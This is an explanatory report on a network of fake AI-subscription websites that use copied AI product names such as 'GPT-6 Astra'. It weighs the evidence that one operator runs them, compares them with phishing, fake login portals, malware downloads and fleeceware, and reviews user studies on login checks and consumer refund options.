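A seller can deceive buyers about who they are paying or about what they will get. A site that uses a copied name does the first, even if the tool works. Someone who pays $89 believing that OpenAI is the seller is wrong about something important, whether or not GPT-6 Astra answers their questions. This may or may not meet a legal test for deception. If the site uses an invented name, any deception would have to be in the product or in the claims on the page.

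### What happened after someone paid?

It is not publicly known whether the researchers bought a plan. Dasic's description of a typical visit ends at the price list, which suggests they didn't. Without a purchase, nobody outside the network can say whether a subscriber received a good tool, a poor one or nothing. Taking $249 and delivering nothing would be fraud under any brand name, but selling a working tool at a high price under an unfamiliar brand might only be a bad deal.

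It is also unclear how many people paid and who received the money. Markovic mentions no victims.

The number of sites is a poor guide to the number of victims. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency scam with about 250 web domains. DomainTools, a company that researches domain names and online threats, could trace only two likely victims, who had lost about $300 between them. Two of the scam's Bitcoin wallets had received about 1.5 bitcoin, but all of it came from one address that apparently belonged to the scammer, possibly to make the wallets look active. DomainTools thought there were almost certainly more victims because it had traced only part of the money.

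### Could the sellers be genuine resellers?

The most charitable explanation is that the sellers had bought access to real AI models and were reselling it under badly chosen names. Many businesses resell models this way. *Riding the Nano Banana Wave* (2025), by RankmyAI, which ranks AI tools, reports that within weeks of Google releasing an image model known as Nano Banana, more than 85 independent websites were offering access to it under that name. When RankmyAI researched such tools, it often found little information about who ran them.

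*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what some unofficial resellers actually deliver. It identified 17 services that researchers had used to reach models such as GPT-5 without going through the official provider. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid company registration. Eleven were built on open-source reselling software, mostly the same program or a version derived from it, so shared code is normal in this market too.

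The team then tested 24 endpoints, the connections through which customers reach a particular model, at three of the services. They sent each one test questions and compared the answers with the fingerprint of the model it was supposed to be. Eleven failed this test, and three others differed substantially from the official model. The other ten showed neither problem. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official connection but about 37% through the resellers.

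Zhang and colleagues point out that a mismatch doesn't establish that the reseller meant to deceive anyone. They studied services for software developers, so their failure rate can't be applied to consumer subscription sites. But their results show that an anonymous seller using shared software may or may not deliver the advertised model.

The subscription sites' copied names are the hardest fact to reconcile with honest resale. A reseller could choose an original brand and mention GPT-6 Astra in the product description. A reseller could also sell access to Astra, but not to Omegle, which no longer exists. People install DaVinci Resolve on their own computers, so reselling access to an AI model would not explain a site with that name.

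The borrowed customer list is weaker evidence, because a careless reseller could have forgotten to remove it from the kit's demo page. The missing company details are also weak evidence, since most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues found were just as hard to identify. An honest reseller might also offer no free trial, because it has to pay the model's provider for each use.

Many of the unfamiliar brands could therefore plausibly be resellers, and the fake GPT-6 Astra site may have delivered the real model. But a reseller who poses as OpenAI still misleads buyers about who they are buying from.

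### How strong is the evidence for one operator?

Malwarebytes' phrase "a single operator, or closely connected group" allows for several people. The inference is based on the identical files and the related email addresses.

The files are weak evidence that one operator runs the sites, because they came with the kit. If Malwarebytes found the network by searching for those files, the match would not be evidence of common ownership, since the search would have returned any kit customer's site. It is unclear how the researchers compiled their list.

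Identical files would be stronger evidence of a single operator if they contained something the operator had added, such as an unusual spelling mistake or custom code. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network of more than 200 low-quality sites built to earn advertising money. Researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising, found the fraudsters' AI instructions exposed in the sites' code. Unrelated operators are unlikely to write the same detailed instructions. The matching payment pages on the subscription sites are weaker evidence because they came from the kit.

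The email addresses are better evidence because they don't come with the kit. They are probably the addresses on Google's consent screens. If so, using someone else's address would also be hard, because Google restricts which addresses a developer can enter there.

How much the addresses prove depends on what "closely related" means. Ten addresses with the same invented word and consecutive numbers would almost certainly have a common origin, but the words "AI" and "studio" alone would be very weak evidence of one.

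DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) shows how investigators can use this kind of clue. The report covers malicious Chrome extensions, including two whose publishers' Gmail addresses began with "airtronics307" and "tapnetic307". The similarity is suggestive, but DomainTools also relied on the developers' contact details, the servers controlling the extensions and the code for demanding payment to link the extensions to a known campaign. When it found a web domain that matched the name in another of the Gmail addresses, it said it did not know whether the two were connected.

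Malwarebytes' case is weaker, because the email addresses are its only independent clue and their similarity could have other explanations. A web design agency might build sites for many clients and register all the Google applications through its own accounts. The sites would then share an agency, but the money would go to the individual clients. A dealer might also create Google accounts in batches, with similar names, and sell them to people who have never met.

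No specific evidence supports either of these. The simpler explanation is that one person or team opened new accounts as it added sites, so Malwarebytes' inference is probably right for the sites whose addresses closely match. It is less certain that every site in the network belongs to the same owner.

### How investigators link websites

Investigators usually start with a trait that several sites share and then look for other sites that have it. In the cryptocurrency case, DomainTools began with 60 suspicious domains that had the same Google Analytics tag, a piece of code that sends visitor statistics to a particular account. An owner can put the same tag on all their sites to follow the traffic, so a shared tag suggests a shared owner.

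About 11 of the 60 domains were still active and displayed wallet addresses that the researchers could extract. These sites promised to double any cryptocurrency that visitors sent, and many used the names of Elon Musk or Donald Trump. A shared wallet address and similar domain registrations led the researchers to a larger set of sites that imitated real cryptocurrency projects, bringing the total to about 250.

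DomainTools concluded that one actor controlled both sets. Part of its evidence was a tiny payment linking the wallets on two of the giveaway sites. This payment alone would prove little, because anyone can send money to a published wallet address. But both wallets had also received money from the same source, and funds from both later reached the same address, which would be unlikely if the wallets had unrelated owners.

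The security company Bitdefender used a similar method on online shops that hid a recurring subscription in the small print. It identified about 140 sites with this business model, then followed a shared tracking ID and found more than 200. Many led back to a single address in Cyprus, according to the Tom's Guide article *Subscription scams surge across hundreds of fake websites*. A business address links a site to an owner more directly than a similar design does, although unrelated companies can register at the same office.

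These methods can mistakenly link sites run by different people. Someone who copies a web page may also copy its analytics tag, and the original owner then appears to run the copy. The error can spread when investigators link sites in a chain, because a single false link can merge two large groups. If site A shares a tag with site B, and site B shares an email address with site C, all three end up in one group even though A and C have nothing in common.

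Even sites that share a server may have more than one operator. Sicuranext's *Operation Fashion Weak* (2026) describes more than 1,000 fake shops that imitated 71 brands and ran from one kit on one server, which had collected almost 10,000 stolen card details. Sicuranext found more than one criminal group fighting for control of the server and repeatedly hacking each other.

Grouping can also separate sites run by the same people. *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams* (2020) sorted scam websites into 25 campaigns by their ownership and registration details, but warned that different campaigns might be the same people changing their style. Scammers can also change the traits that investigators look for. In *Anansi* (2026), a study of fake job offers, one scammer told researchers that each cryptocurrency payment address was valid for only 30 minutes. The network could therefore be larger than Malwarebytes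 found, though it could also be less unified.

### What evidence would settle the questions?

The most useful records belong to companies that dealt with the operators directly.

| Evidence | Who could provide it | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test purchase | Any buyer | Whether the product works, and which merchant name appears on the card statement |
| Payment accounts | The payment companies | Who received the money, how many people paid and how many wanted it back |
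| Ownership of the Google projects in which developers register their applications | Google | Whether the same accounts control the sign-in on different sites |
| Domain registrations | The companies that sold the domains | Who registered each address and how they paid |
| Purchases of the kit | The kit's seller | Whether the sites trace back to one customer or many |

A test purchase is the easiest of these to obtain. One $89 payment would have shown what the fake GPT-6 Astra site delivered, at least on that day. Purchases from several sites would also have shown whether the money went to the same merchant.

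Payment companies can see connections that outsiders can't. For *ScamChatBot* (2024), a study of scammers who offer to recover people's social media accounts, researchers gave PayPal 743 email addresses that scammers had used. PayPal matched 163 of them to accounts. It found that 33 accounts had similar attributes and behaviour, and these were blocked as a result. In the cryptocurrency case, DomainTools also thought the best remaining leads were outside the public record, in the Binance exchange's identity checks and the details of whoever registered the domains.

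None of these records is conclusive alone, because people can register domains under false names or use someone else's payment account. But if payments to many sites went into one account, that would be much stronger evidence of a common operator than matching files. Determining whether the sites are fraudulent would still require evidence from buyers about whether they got what they paid for.

### Does it matter that Malwarebytes sells security software?

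Malwarebytes sells protection against online threats and promotes its products on the same blog where it publishes its research. A single network of more than 100 fake sites also makes a better story than a collection of poorly documented shops. Readers therefore have good reason to question whether the sites are fake and whether their similarities mean that one operator runs them.

This is a weak reason to doubt the observations themselves. While the sites were online, other people could have checked the prices, the product names and the leftover text. Dasic also includes facts that a company set on exaggerating the threat could have left out, such as that the kit is a legitimate product and that many honest services require payment before use.

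The lack of a second investigation is a bigger problem than the commercial interest, because a mistake in grouping the sites would have reached the news coverage uncorrected. Even a rival security company with the same incentives could provide a useful check by collecting and grouping the sites independently.

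## How do these sites differ from other scams that use AI brand names?

The fake subscription sites asked visitors to choose a plan and pay for it, whereas most scams that use AI brand names take something the victim never meant to hand over, such as a password, a card number or control of a computer. Security software had little to detect, because the login was real and the sites put nothing harmful on the visitor's computer. The closest precedent is fleeceware, apps that push people into paying a recurring fee for something they could get free elsewhere.

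### Stealing card details and logins

In June 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign about ChatGPT Plus. The emails used the sender name "ChatGPT" and asked recipients to update their payment method within seven days, claiming they would otherwise drop to the free plan.

The button in the email redirected the browser through a customer-management service, an Amazon click-tracking address and a link shortener, all legitimate, before it reached the scammers' page. Scammers use such redirects because email filters tend not to block links to well-known domains. The page was probably on a legitimate website that the scammers had broken into. On it, they asked for a name and address, and then for the card number, expiry date and security code.

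Microsoft counted 4,500 of these emails in the attack it detected on 5 May, 97% of them sent to South Africa. The wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 in one day to South Africa, Switzerland and Austria. The number of recipients who entered their card details is unknown.

The emails and the fake GPT-6 Astra site both exploited interest in paid ChatGPT plans. Someone who fell for the email gave a card number to a criminal who could try to charge any amount, while someone who chose the $89 plan agreed to a stated price, though they may have been mistaken about the seller. No one has reported that the subscription sites misused card details or charged more than they advertised, but no test purchase is on record.

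Other scammers have used AI brand names to steal logins. *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026), published by The Hacker News on 6 October, covers research by Island, which makes a web browser for businesses. Island found sites posing as advertising tools for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and several other AI products. Each promised a plausible service, such as a Monday briefing on the customer's Google Ads from the ChatGPT version or help managing several clients' accounts from the Gemini version. Fake invitation emails probably brought people to the sites.

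When a visitor clicked "Connect" to link an advertising account, the page drew a fake browser window inside the real one, with Google's login address in its address bar. The real browser was still on the scammers' site, so the scammers received whatever the visitor typed.

A scammer watched the login as it happened and tried the password on the real account. If the account required a one-time code, the scammer could prompt the visitor for one in the imitation window. The scammer could choose a text message, an authenticator app or one of several other methods, and could reject a code to make the visitor enter another.

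Like the subscription sites, these portals had a polished page for an AI product and a button for signing in with Google. But the portals' login window was only a drawn imitation, while the subscription sites sent people to Google itself. The portals were also topical. One of them, museads.ai, appeared on 16 September, a little over a week after Meta launched an AI agent called Muse. The number of people who lost accounts is unknown.

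### Malware on Claude's own website

Fake downloads can expose more than fake logins, because they can give an attacker access to much of what is on a computer. Moravec (2026) described one such case for Gen Digital on 26 October in *How Criminals Abuse Claude’s Own Website to Spread Malware*. A fake "Download Claude" page appeared on claude.ai, which belongs to Claude's maker, Anthropic. Claude lets its users publish conversations and small web pages, so the attackers could publish false installation instructions there without breaking into the site. They bought Google ads to bring people to the instructions.

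The page gave Mac users a command instead of an installer and told them to paste it into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands, and press Enter. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. It can also replace the Ledger and Trezor wallet apps with altered versions that ask for the recovery phrase, which anyone can use to take the cryptocurrency. Moravec found a similar campaign against Windows users that also relied on Claude's sharing features and Google ads.

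Checking the domain would have misled a careful visitor here, much as it did on the subscription sites, because Anthropic hosted the page at claude.ai but had not written it. On one version of the page, the only warning was a thin banner that read "Content is user-generated and unverified."

Moravec gives no number of victims, but Microsoft's report has figures for other fake AI downloads. On 13 March 2026, one run of a campaign targeted more than 66,000 devices. It probably reached people through free film-streaming sites, and it offered them a nonexistent "Awesome AI Windows plugin".

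Another campaign imitated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese AI model. Within hours of the model's preview on 24 April, an attacker set up a convincing page for it on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Microsoft recorded the first download by a victim about four hours later. The same malicious file also appeared under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code and other AI products. The subscription sites also used the same files under many product names, but those files came from an ordinary website kit.

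### Overpriced chatbot apps

The security company Sophos coined the word "fleeceware" for a type of app it first found in 2019. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Sophos (2023) reported on five such apps in the Google and Apple app stores. Their developers claimed that all five used ChatGPT's technology, and one was called "Chat GBT".

According to Sophos, fleeceware overcharges for functions that are free elsewhere and uses pressure or trickery to get people to subscribe. The free versions of the chatbot apps did almost nothing and showed constant advertisements. Some apps offered a short free trial that turned into a paid subscription. Deleting an app doesn't cancel its subscription, so people who deleted one often didn't realise they were still paying.

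OpenAI offered basic ChatGPT free on its website at the time. The iPhone version of Chat GBT, called Ask AI Assistant, cost $6 a week ($312 a year) after a three-day trial. Another app, Genie, cost $7 a week or $70 a year. A year of weekly payments for Genie came to $364, more than five times the annual price.

According to Sophos, these apps did not break the app stores' security or privacy rules, so the stores rarely rejected them. The subscription sites avoided Google's stricter reviews for a similar reason, as both sets of checks mainly covered a different kind of harm.

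Apple and Google had already introduced rules against fleeceware after 2019, and some of the chatbot apps were gone from the stores by the time Sophos published its report. But in November 2025, Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* still listed fleeceware with "exorbitant fees" among the scams that impersonated popular AI services. The advisory is evidence that such apps still existed, but it doesn't measure how common they were.

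Fleeceware is the closest precedent because its developers also made money from subscriptions people had agreed to. They used a famous AI name, charged far more than the original and did not need to steal passwords. Sophos also found that fleeceware apps inflated their ratings with fake reviews, and some of the subscription sites displayed ratings that nobody could verify.

However, the cheapest plan on the fake GPT-6 Astra site would have cost $1,068 over a year, more than three times as much as Ask AI Assistant. Fleeceware often depends on people forgetting a small weekly charge, and a charge of $89 or more is harder to overlook. A buyer on the Astra site would have had to believe, at least when paying, that the product was worth the money.

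The subscription sites also don't fully meet Sophos's definition. GPT-6 Astra was not free elsewhere, although OpenAI's $20 plan included some use of it. The sites that Malwarebytes examined had no free trial that could turn into a paid plan.

More importantly, fleeceware usually gave customers an app of some kind, even if it worked badly, and let them try a limited version first. Nobody knows what subscribers to the September sites received. The app store also gave customers a standard way to cancel and a place to report the developer, while buyers on an independent website had to rely on whatever cancellation page and contact address the seller provided. The network was worse than fleeceware if its products didn't work, and otherwise roughly the same scheme without the app store.

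### Why did security tools have little to catch?

The table compares the five schemes. The last column lists defences that might detect each one.

| Scheme | What it takes | Is the login page genuine? | Does the victim get a product? | What can notice it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Plus payment emails | Card details, name and address | The scam asks for no login | No | Email filters and browser warnings |
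| Fake advertising portals | Passwords and one-time codes | No, the window is a drawing | No | Password managers and passkeys |
| Fake Claude download page | Passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency | The scam asks for no login | No, only malware | Malware scanners |
| Fleeceware | Subscription fees | No false login in the cases Sophos reported | Usually a poor one | App-store review, or a price comparison |
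| The September 2026 network | Subscription fees, basic Google account details and any uploaded files | Yes | Unknown | A buyer who checks the seller and the price |

A password manager saves each password with the address of the website it belongs to. On museads.ai, the browser's real address was museads.ai, whatever the drawn window showed, so the manager would not have offered to fill in the Google password. A careful user might have wondered why. On the subscription sites, the login page was at Google's own address, so the manager would have filled in the password as usual.

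Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get into an account. The advertising portals got around this by collecting the code too. A passkey would have been safer, because it works only on the website where its owner created it and gives the visitor no code to pass on. Two-factor login didn't help on the subscription sites, because visitors were choosing to sign in to their own accounts. No impostor was trying to log in, and any code went to Google.

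Malware scanners look for harmful files and suspicious behaviour by programs, but they can miss malware. The "AI plugin" that Microsoft described looked trustworthy because it had a fraudulently obtained Microsoft signing certificate, and it did nothing suspicious until the user clicked "Continue". A scanner could still detect it once it acted. Markovic reports no malware downloads on the subscription sites that Malwarebytes examined, so a scanner would have had no harmful file to find.

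Some security products also block known bad websites. This could have worked against the network, but only after someone had found a site and judged it deceptive. That judgment is fairly easy for a site named GPT-6 Astra and much harder for an unfamiliar brand that may be a real small business. Each new site also cost so little that an operator could have replaced a blocked one.

A filter that recognises copied brand names could also have helped, at least with the imitation sites. It would have needed to distinguish them from legitimate sites that review GPT-6 Astra, teach people to use it or sell products built on it.

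### How large are these scams?

The figures for the different schemes measure different things. Microsoft counted emails and targeted devices, not people who lost money. Other researchers count web domains. *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks* (Jungco, 2026) reported in November that Island had found 186 domains resembling those of AI products. Only some of them led to browser hijackers or to ClickFix, which tricks people into running a harmful command themselves. The subscription network had more than 100 sites, over half of Island's count, but it may not have had over half as many victims.

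Only Sophos gives revenue figures. The fleeceware app Ask AI Assistant made $10,000 in March 2023, and Genie, a similar app, made $1 million in about a month. At $89 a payment, the subscription network would have needed about 112 payments a month, or roughly one per site, to match Ask AI Assistant, and more than 11,000 to match Genie. Fleeceware revenue can't provide a useful estimate of the network's income because it differed a hundredfold between these two apps.

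The best-known national figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it classed as "AI Related". These involved losses of $893,346,472, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints.

The label applies to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, even if the victim can't show that the criminal used it. Such a complaint could concern a cloned voice asking for money, a chatbot used by a romance scammer, or an AI product that never worked. The label leaves out cases in which AI played a part but the victim didn't notice, which the FBI believes is common in investment scams.

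Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. In some of these, criminals used AI to hold thousands of conversations with potential victims or to make videos of celebrities recommending an investment, methods that have little in common with selling a subscription.

The most relevant category is probably "non-payment/non-delivery", which covers goods and services that never arrive or are worse than promised, as well as sellers who were never paid. The FBI recorded 609 AI-related complaints in this category, with losses of $3.7 million, less than 0.5% of all AI-related losses. But each complaint has only one crime type, so a complaint about an imitation site could have been counted under phishing or counterfeiting instead.

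The breakdown is incomplete as well. The listed crime types add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves almost 9,000 complaints and $95 million unaccounted for. Some of these complaints could concern subscriptions, so $3.7 million is not an upper limit even for reported losses.

None of these figures can be used to estimate what people lost to the September network. The FBI's data cover 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so no complaint in the data can be about the fake GPT-6 Astra site. Some of the network's other sites may have existed in 2025, but their launch dates are not public. Even with those dates, nobody could work out the network's share from the report, because its totals don't identify individual sellers.

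Small losses are also likely to be missing. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, and the average in the non-delivery category was about $6,100. Someone who lost $89 on a disappointing subscription might ask for a refund or give up. They might not think of it as a crime, especially if the site gave them a tool that partly worked.

The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for unreported losses and estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures, so the federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to each. This may better estimate the national total, but people probably report an $89 subscription less often than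 the loss of their savings. The FBI's AI figure also combines different crimes, most of which have nothing to do with subscriptions, and multiplying it by seven doesn't separate them.

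## Which checks expose such a site, and do people make them?

The fake GPT-6 Astra site would have passed two familiar safety checks, the padlock and the address of the login page. A buyer could have exposed it by comparing its web address with OpenAI's or by looking up how OpenAI sells the model. Studies of logins suggest that many people consider very little before signing in, and that careful people think mostly about their data and much less about who the seller is.

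### Checks on the fake GPT-6 Astra site

The table shows how the fake Astra site and a typical site with an unfamiliar brand do on the usual checks. "Pass" means the check gives a buyer no reason for concern, and "fail" means it gives a good reason not to pay.

| Check | Fake GPT-6 Astra site | Site with an unfamiliar brand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Padlock | Pass | Pass |
| Address of the login page | Pass: it was Google's | Pass: it was Google's |
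| The site's own domain | Fail: it was not OpenAI's | Inconclusive: there is no known address to compare |
| Application name on the consent screen | Probably a pass: it seems to have matched the site | A pass if the operator used one name throughout |
| Developer contact | Inconclusive: it is unclear what address this site showed | Inconclusive: honest small developers use free webmail too |
| Company name and postal address | Probably a fail: the network's sites usually gave neither | Inconclusive: a careless beginner may leave them out |
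| Independent reviews or an app-store listing | Fail, if the buyer looks up the seller and not the model | Inconclusive: a new product may have neither |
| Trial before payment | Inconclusive: many honest services charge first | Inconclusive, for the same reason |

The site passed checks that relied on things its operators could arrange. Anyone can get a padlock for a domain they control, and Google's login page is genuine no matter which site sends visitors to it. To catch an imitation, a buyer has to compare the site with information from an independent source.

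Malwarebytes recommends confirming that the web address matches the intended product, and not trusting the name or logo alone, according to Markovic. This is the strongest check against an imitation site, because the operators can copy OpenAI's page but can't host their own site on OpenAI's domain. The check is harder to apply when the product is an AI model. OpenAI sold Astra to individuals as part of ChatGPT, so a newcomer who had heard only the model's name might not know which address to expect. A domain containing the words "GPT-6 Astra" could look more fitting than the real one. The right domain also doesn't guarantee a safe page, since the fake Claude download instructions were on claude.ai.

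The advice to compare the name on the consent screen with the brand on the site would probably have helped less, because the same people chose both names. Comparing them catches only careless operators, though these may well have been careless, since they left "boilerplate" in the name of a paid plan. The developer contact is harder to fake, but users can easily overlook it.

Anyone who thought they were buying from OpenAI should have been suspicious when the site gave no company details. Such details would not have proved much, though, because an impostor can copy a real company's address.

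Malwarebytes also tells buyers to search for the product separately, look for an official website or app-store listing, and ignore the ratings on the seller's own pages. A search for Astra's official website would have led to OpenAI's announcement and, after a little more reading, to the $20 plan. A search for reviews could have misled the buyer, because praise for the real model isn't evidence that a site using its name is genuine. The buyer needs to look up the site's address or the seller. Even then, search results can include advertisements for fakes, and app stores have carried overpriced chatbot apps with names close to ChatGPT's.

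The lack of a trial is the least useful warning sign because, as Dasic concedes, many legitimate services also charge before use. Astra itself normally required a paid plan, so a buyer who insisted on a trial before paying would have turned down the real product too.

For the unfamiliar brands, no check in the table is conclusive, so the buyer has to decide how much to risk. A plan at under $10 a month is much less risky than one at $2,000 a year, at least for someone who doesn't upload private files.

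### What do people think the padlock means?

People often don't think about the padlock while shopping. *Security Mental Model* (2018) gave participants a car-buying task with four screenshots of web addresses. One had a plain green padlock, one a padlock crossed out in red, and two had padlocks with warning triangles. The researchers deliberately avoided words such as "security" and "trust" in the question. Only a few people chose the plain green padlock, the safest option, and only two of them gave security as the reason. Another participant thought an address with a warning triangle looked "professional" and "secure".

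People who are asked to judge a website do seem to judge it less favourably when the padlock is missing. In a short test for *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014), researchers removed the padlock from a screenshot of a genuine site, and the share of favourable responses fell from 71% to 48%.

Both studies are old, and browsers have since changed their security symbols, but the results are compatible. People may rarely look for a padlock without prompting, yet become suspicious if they are thinking about safety and can't find one. The subscription sites had a padlock, which removed a possible reason for suspicion. Checking for it would have falsely reassured a visitor who believed that a padlock identifies an honest seller.

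### What do people consider before they log in?

Visitors to the subscription sites had to sign in before they reached the price list. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023) studied how people choose between login options. They showed each of 200 people in the United States and Canada a screenshot of the login page for Airbnb, the broadcaster CBC, The New York Times or the shopping site Rakuten. Participants chose an option and could explain why. They then saw which data the site would request through Google, Facebook and Apple, and chose again.

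| Login option | First choice | Choice after seeing the data requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 89 | 60 |
| Facebook | 11 | 11 |
| Apple | 10 | 42 |
| Email address or phone number | 90 | 87 |

56 people (28%) changed their choice, 48 of them to a more private option. Convenience and habit were the main reasons for the first choices. People who chose Google often said they were already logged in to Gmail or had used Google for years. People cited privacy for 12% of the first choices and 37% of the second. One participant who switched from Google to Apple didn't want the site to sell their email address and wrote, "I already get enough junk mail."

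The 28% may overstate the effect of the information. Everyone saw the data requests, so there was no comparison group that chose twice without seeing them. The second list also had more options than the first, including Apple's feature for hiding a user's real name and email address, which 30 people picked. Because participants were looking at screenshots, they were reporting what they would do, with no account or purchase at stake.

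The amount of data requested made a difference. Rakuten requested access to the email messages of people who logged in with Google, and the number choosing Google fell from 25 to 10. The New York Times requested a name, email address and profile picture through Google or Facebook, the same three items as the subscription sites, and the number choosing either login fell from 24 to 15. At CBC, whose Google request was slightly longer, the number fell only from 19 to 16, and many who chose Google said they found the request acceptable.

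Someone who judged sites by the data they request would therefore have worried more about Rakuten, a genuine shop, than about the fake Astra site. A tool that displays these requests can help people protect their privacy, but here it would have shown only that the seller, who was posing as someone else, asked for little data.

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 people for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*. Of these, 89% recalled logging in to another service with Google, and 52% recalled giving an outside application access to their Google account. For a second survey, 214 of the 432 returned and installed a browser extension that read the list of services connected to their accounts.

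The extension found at least one Google sign-in for 86% of the returning participants, and those people averaged 13 each. Some had forgotten they had ever used one. Of the 19 returning participants who had earlier answered "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they had, 16 had one on their account.

The researchers then asked the 184 people with a connected sign-in about five factors that Google advises users to consider:

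| Factor | Share who said they considered it |
| --- | --- |
| How secure the application or website is | 83% |
| How it will use their data | 77% |
| Who else can see their data on it | 72% |
| Whether they can delete their data | 57% |
| Whether it will tell them if something changes | 48% |

None of the five factors is directly about who runs the site, so a person could consider all of them carefully and still not ask whether OpenAI was behind "GPT-6 Astra".

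People also seemed less careful when they answered in their own words. When the first survey asked what they had considered before using a Google sign-in, 55 mentioned convenience, 42 had few concerns or considerations, 29 mentioned security, and 26 mentioned trust in the particular website or service. Agreeing that security matters is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and Balash and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

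Of survey participants with a connected sign-in, 78% said they rarely or never reviewed their list of connected services. After seeing those services in the survey, 95% of participants wanted a reminder to review them at least once a year.

The small data request might still have made some visitors hesitate. Balash and colleagues asked participants about the permissions of applications already connected to their accounts. Of the most common permissions, seeing "personal info" concerned participants most, more than changing a calendar or deleting email. They also felt least confident that they understood it. Someone who is uneasy about sharing a name and picture may leave a dishonest site, but would also leave an honest one.

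Two studies from 2026 had different results. *OAuthHub* (2026) proposes a way to limit the data that applications receive. Participants in its survey generally understood the permission requests they saw, and in each of three scenarios, more than 40% leaned towards refusing the original request. Many worried that an application would get more data than it needed, especially sensitive data. The subscription sites asked for little data, so people with this worry had little reason to refuse.

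*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) found much less caution. In this randomised experiment, 293 people each went through one of six versions of a consent process for a children's learning app. In the versions that didn't require participants to show they understood the terms before agreeing, 97.3% of those who scored below 80% on a comprehension quiz agreed anyway. A privacy policy is much harder to absorb than Google's three-item sign-in screen, so the same figure wouldn't apply there. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat a click on "continue" as evidence that someone has read the page.

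None of these studies measured how many people compare a shop's domain with the product maker's, or look up a seller before paying. Those checks would have exposed the fake Astra site.

### Does a Google login make a seller look more trustworthy?

The fake subscription sites sent users to Google's genuine sign-in page, and some people trust sites that do this. One participant in a study by Balash and colleagues wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." Another said, "I generally trust anything that leads to that Google SSO page." SSO stands for single sign-on, which means using one account to log in to many sites.

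It is unclear how common this belief is. It came up in only seven answers to one of the survey's open questions and four to another, fewer than the 26 that mentioned trust in the website itself. Morkonda and colleagues saw the same transfer of trust, more often with Google than with Facebook or Apple. But only 13 of their participants gave a reason related to trust for their first choice, and seven of those were avoiding all three companies because they distrusted them. Morkonda and colleagues also note that earlier studies found people relying on the reputation of the site they were logging in to.

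A familiar login can also put people off. Penn State (2020) described an experiment set on dating and relationship sites about how privacy worries deter people from logging in with a social media account. Sundar, one of the researchers, thought the findings applied equally to sites that handle financial transactions. A Google button on a paid AI site might therefore attract some customers and deter others.

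The closest experiment on trust in sellers, *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, tested links between websites. When one site linked to another, people were more likely to think that the two organisations were similar and did business together. Those impressions increased their trust in the linked site, and people who trusted a site more were also more willing to buy from it.

Any seller can send visitors to Google to sign in, just as any seller can link to a famous company's home page. However, Google's consent screen also names the application and then sends the visitor back to it, which could look like a recommendation from Google. The experiment makes this effect plausible but does not show that it occurs.

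No known experiment has tested whether a Google sign-in makes an unknown seller look more trustworthy. The login studies measured privacy choices, opinions and recall, and their participants weren't deciding whether to buy anything. Markovic's view that the genuine sign-in is what made these sites convincing is therefore untested.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a Google login makes people more willing to pay. Researchers could invent an AI product and show everyone the same sales page, with a Google login for half the participants and an ordinary email form for the rest, then ask whether they would pay. With about 700 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share willing to buy. At the £1.50 each that Morkonda and colleagues paid their participants, payments would total about £2,100. Participants would need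 to go through the whole login, including the consent screen, because seeing the product's name on Google's page may influence them more than a button on the seller's page.

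## Who can stop the sites, and how can a buyer recover money?

A buyer's best chance of a refund is through the bank that issued the card, because the seller may be impossible to identify. No single company can shut down the whole network. Google can block an application's sign-in, a payment company can close the account that receives the money, and a host or domain registrar can take a site offline, but an operator can set up a new application, account or site.

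No arrest, lawsuit or regulatory action against the network had become public by early December 2026. Hosts and registrars rarely announce takedowns, so some of the sites may have gone offline without a public report.

### Cancelling the subscription

A buyer should first save evidence of what the site was selling, since the page could change or vanish. The useful records are the sales page with its full web address, the plan and price, the receipt, and the merchant name on the card statement, which may differ from the site's name. A copy of the account's payment history could also help.

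The next step is to cancel the plan in the account settings and email the seller to ask for a refund. Even if the seller never answers, the buyer can use the email's date to show the bank when they cancelled. Markovic warns that the lack of company details could make a refund or a dispute difficult. OpenAI can't cancel or refund a plan bought from the fake GPT-6 Astra site, because it didn't sell the plan.

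Cancelling a subscription doesn't bring back money already paid, and it stops later charges only if the seller cooperates. If the charges continue, the buyer can ask the bank to stop them. British cardholders can withdraw permission for a recurring payment by telling their bank. In the United States, people who pay by debit card can stop a recurring payment if they tell their bank at least three business days before it is due. Getting a new card may not stop the charges, because card networks run services that can pass the new number to merchants who regularly charge the old one.

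Buyers should also check for charges they never approved. *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025), an analysis of fake online shops by Recorded Future, a company that tracks cybercrime, describes one campaign that attempted two payments in a row after a victim authorised a purchase. Nobody has reported this on the subscription sites.

### Disputing the charge

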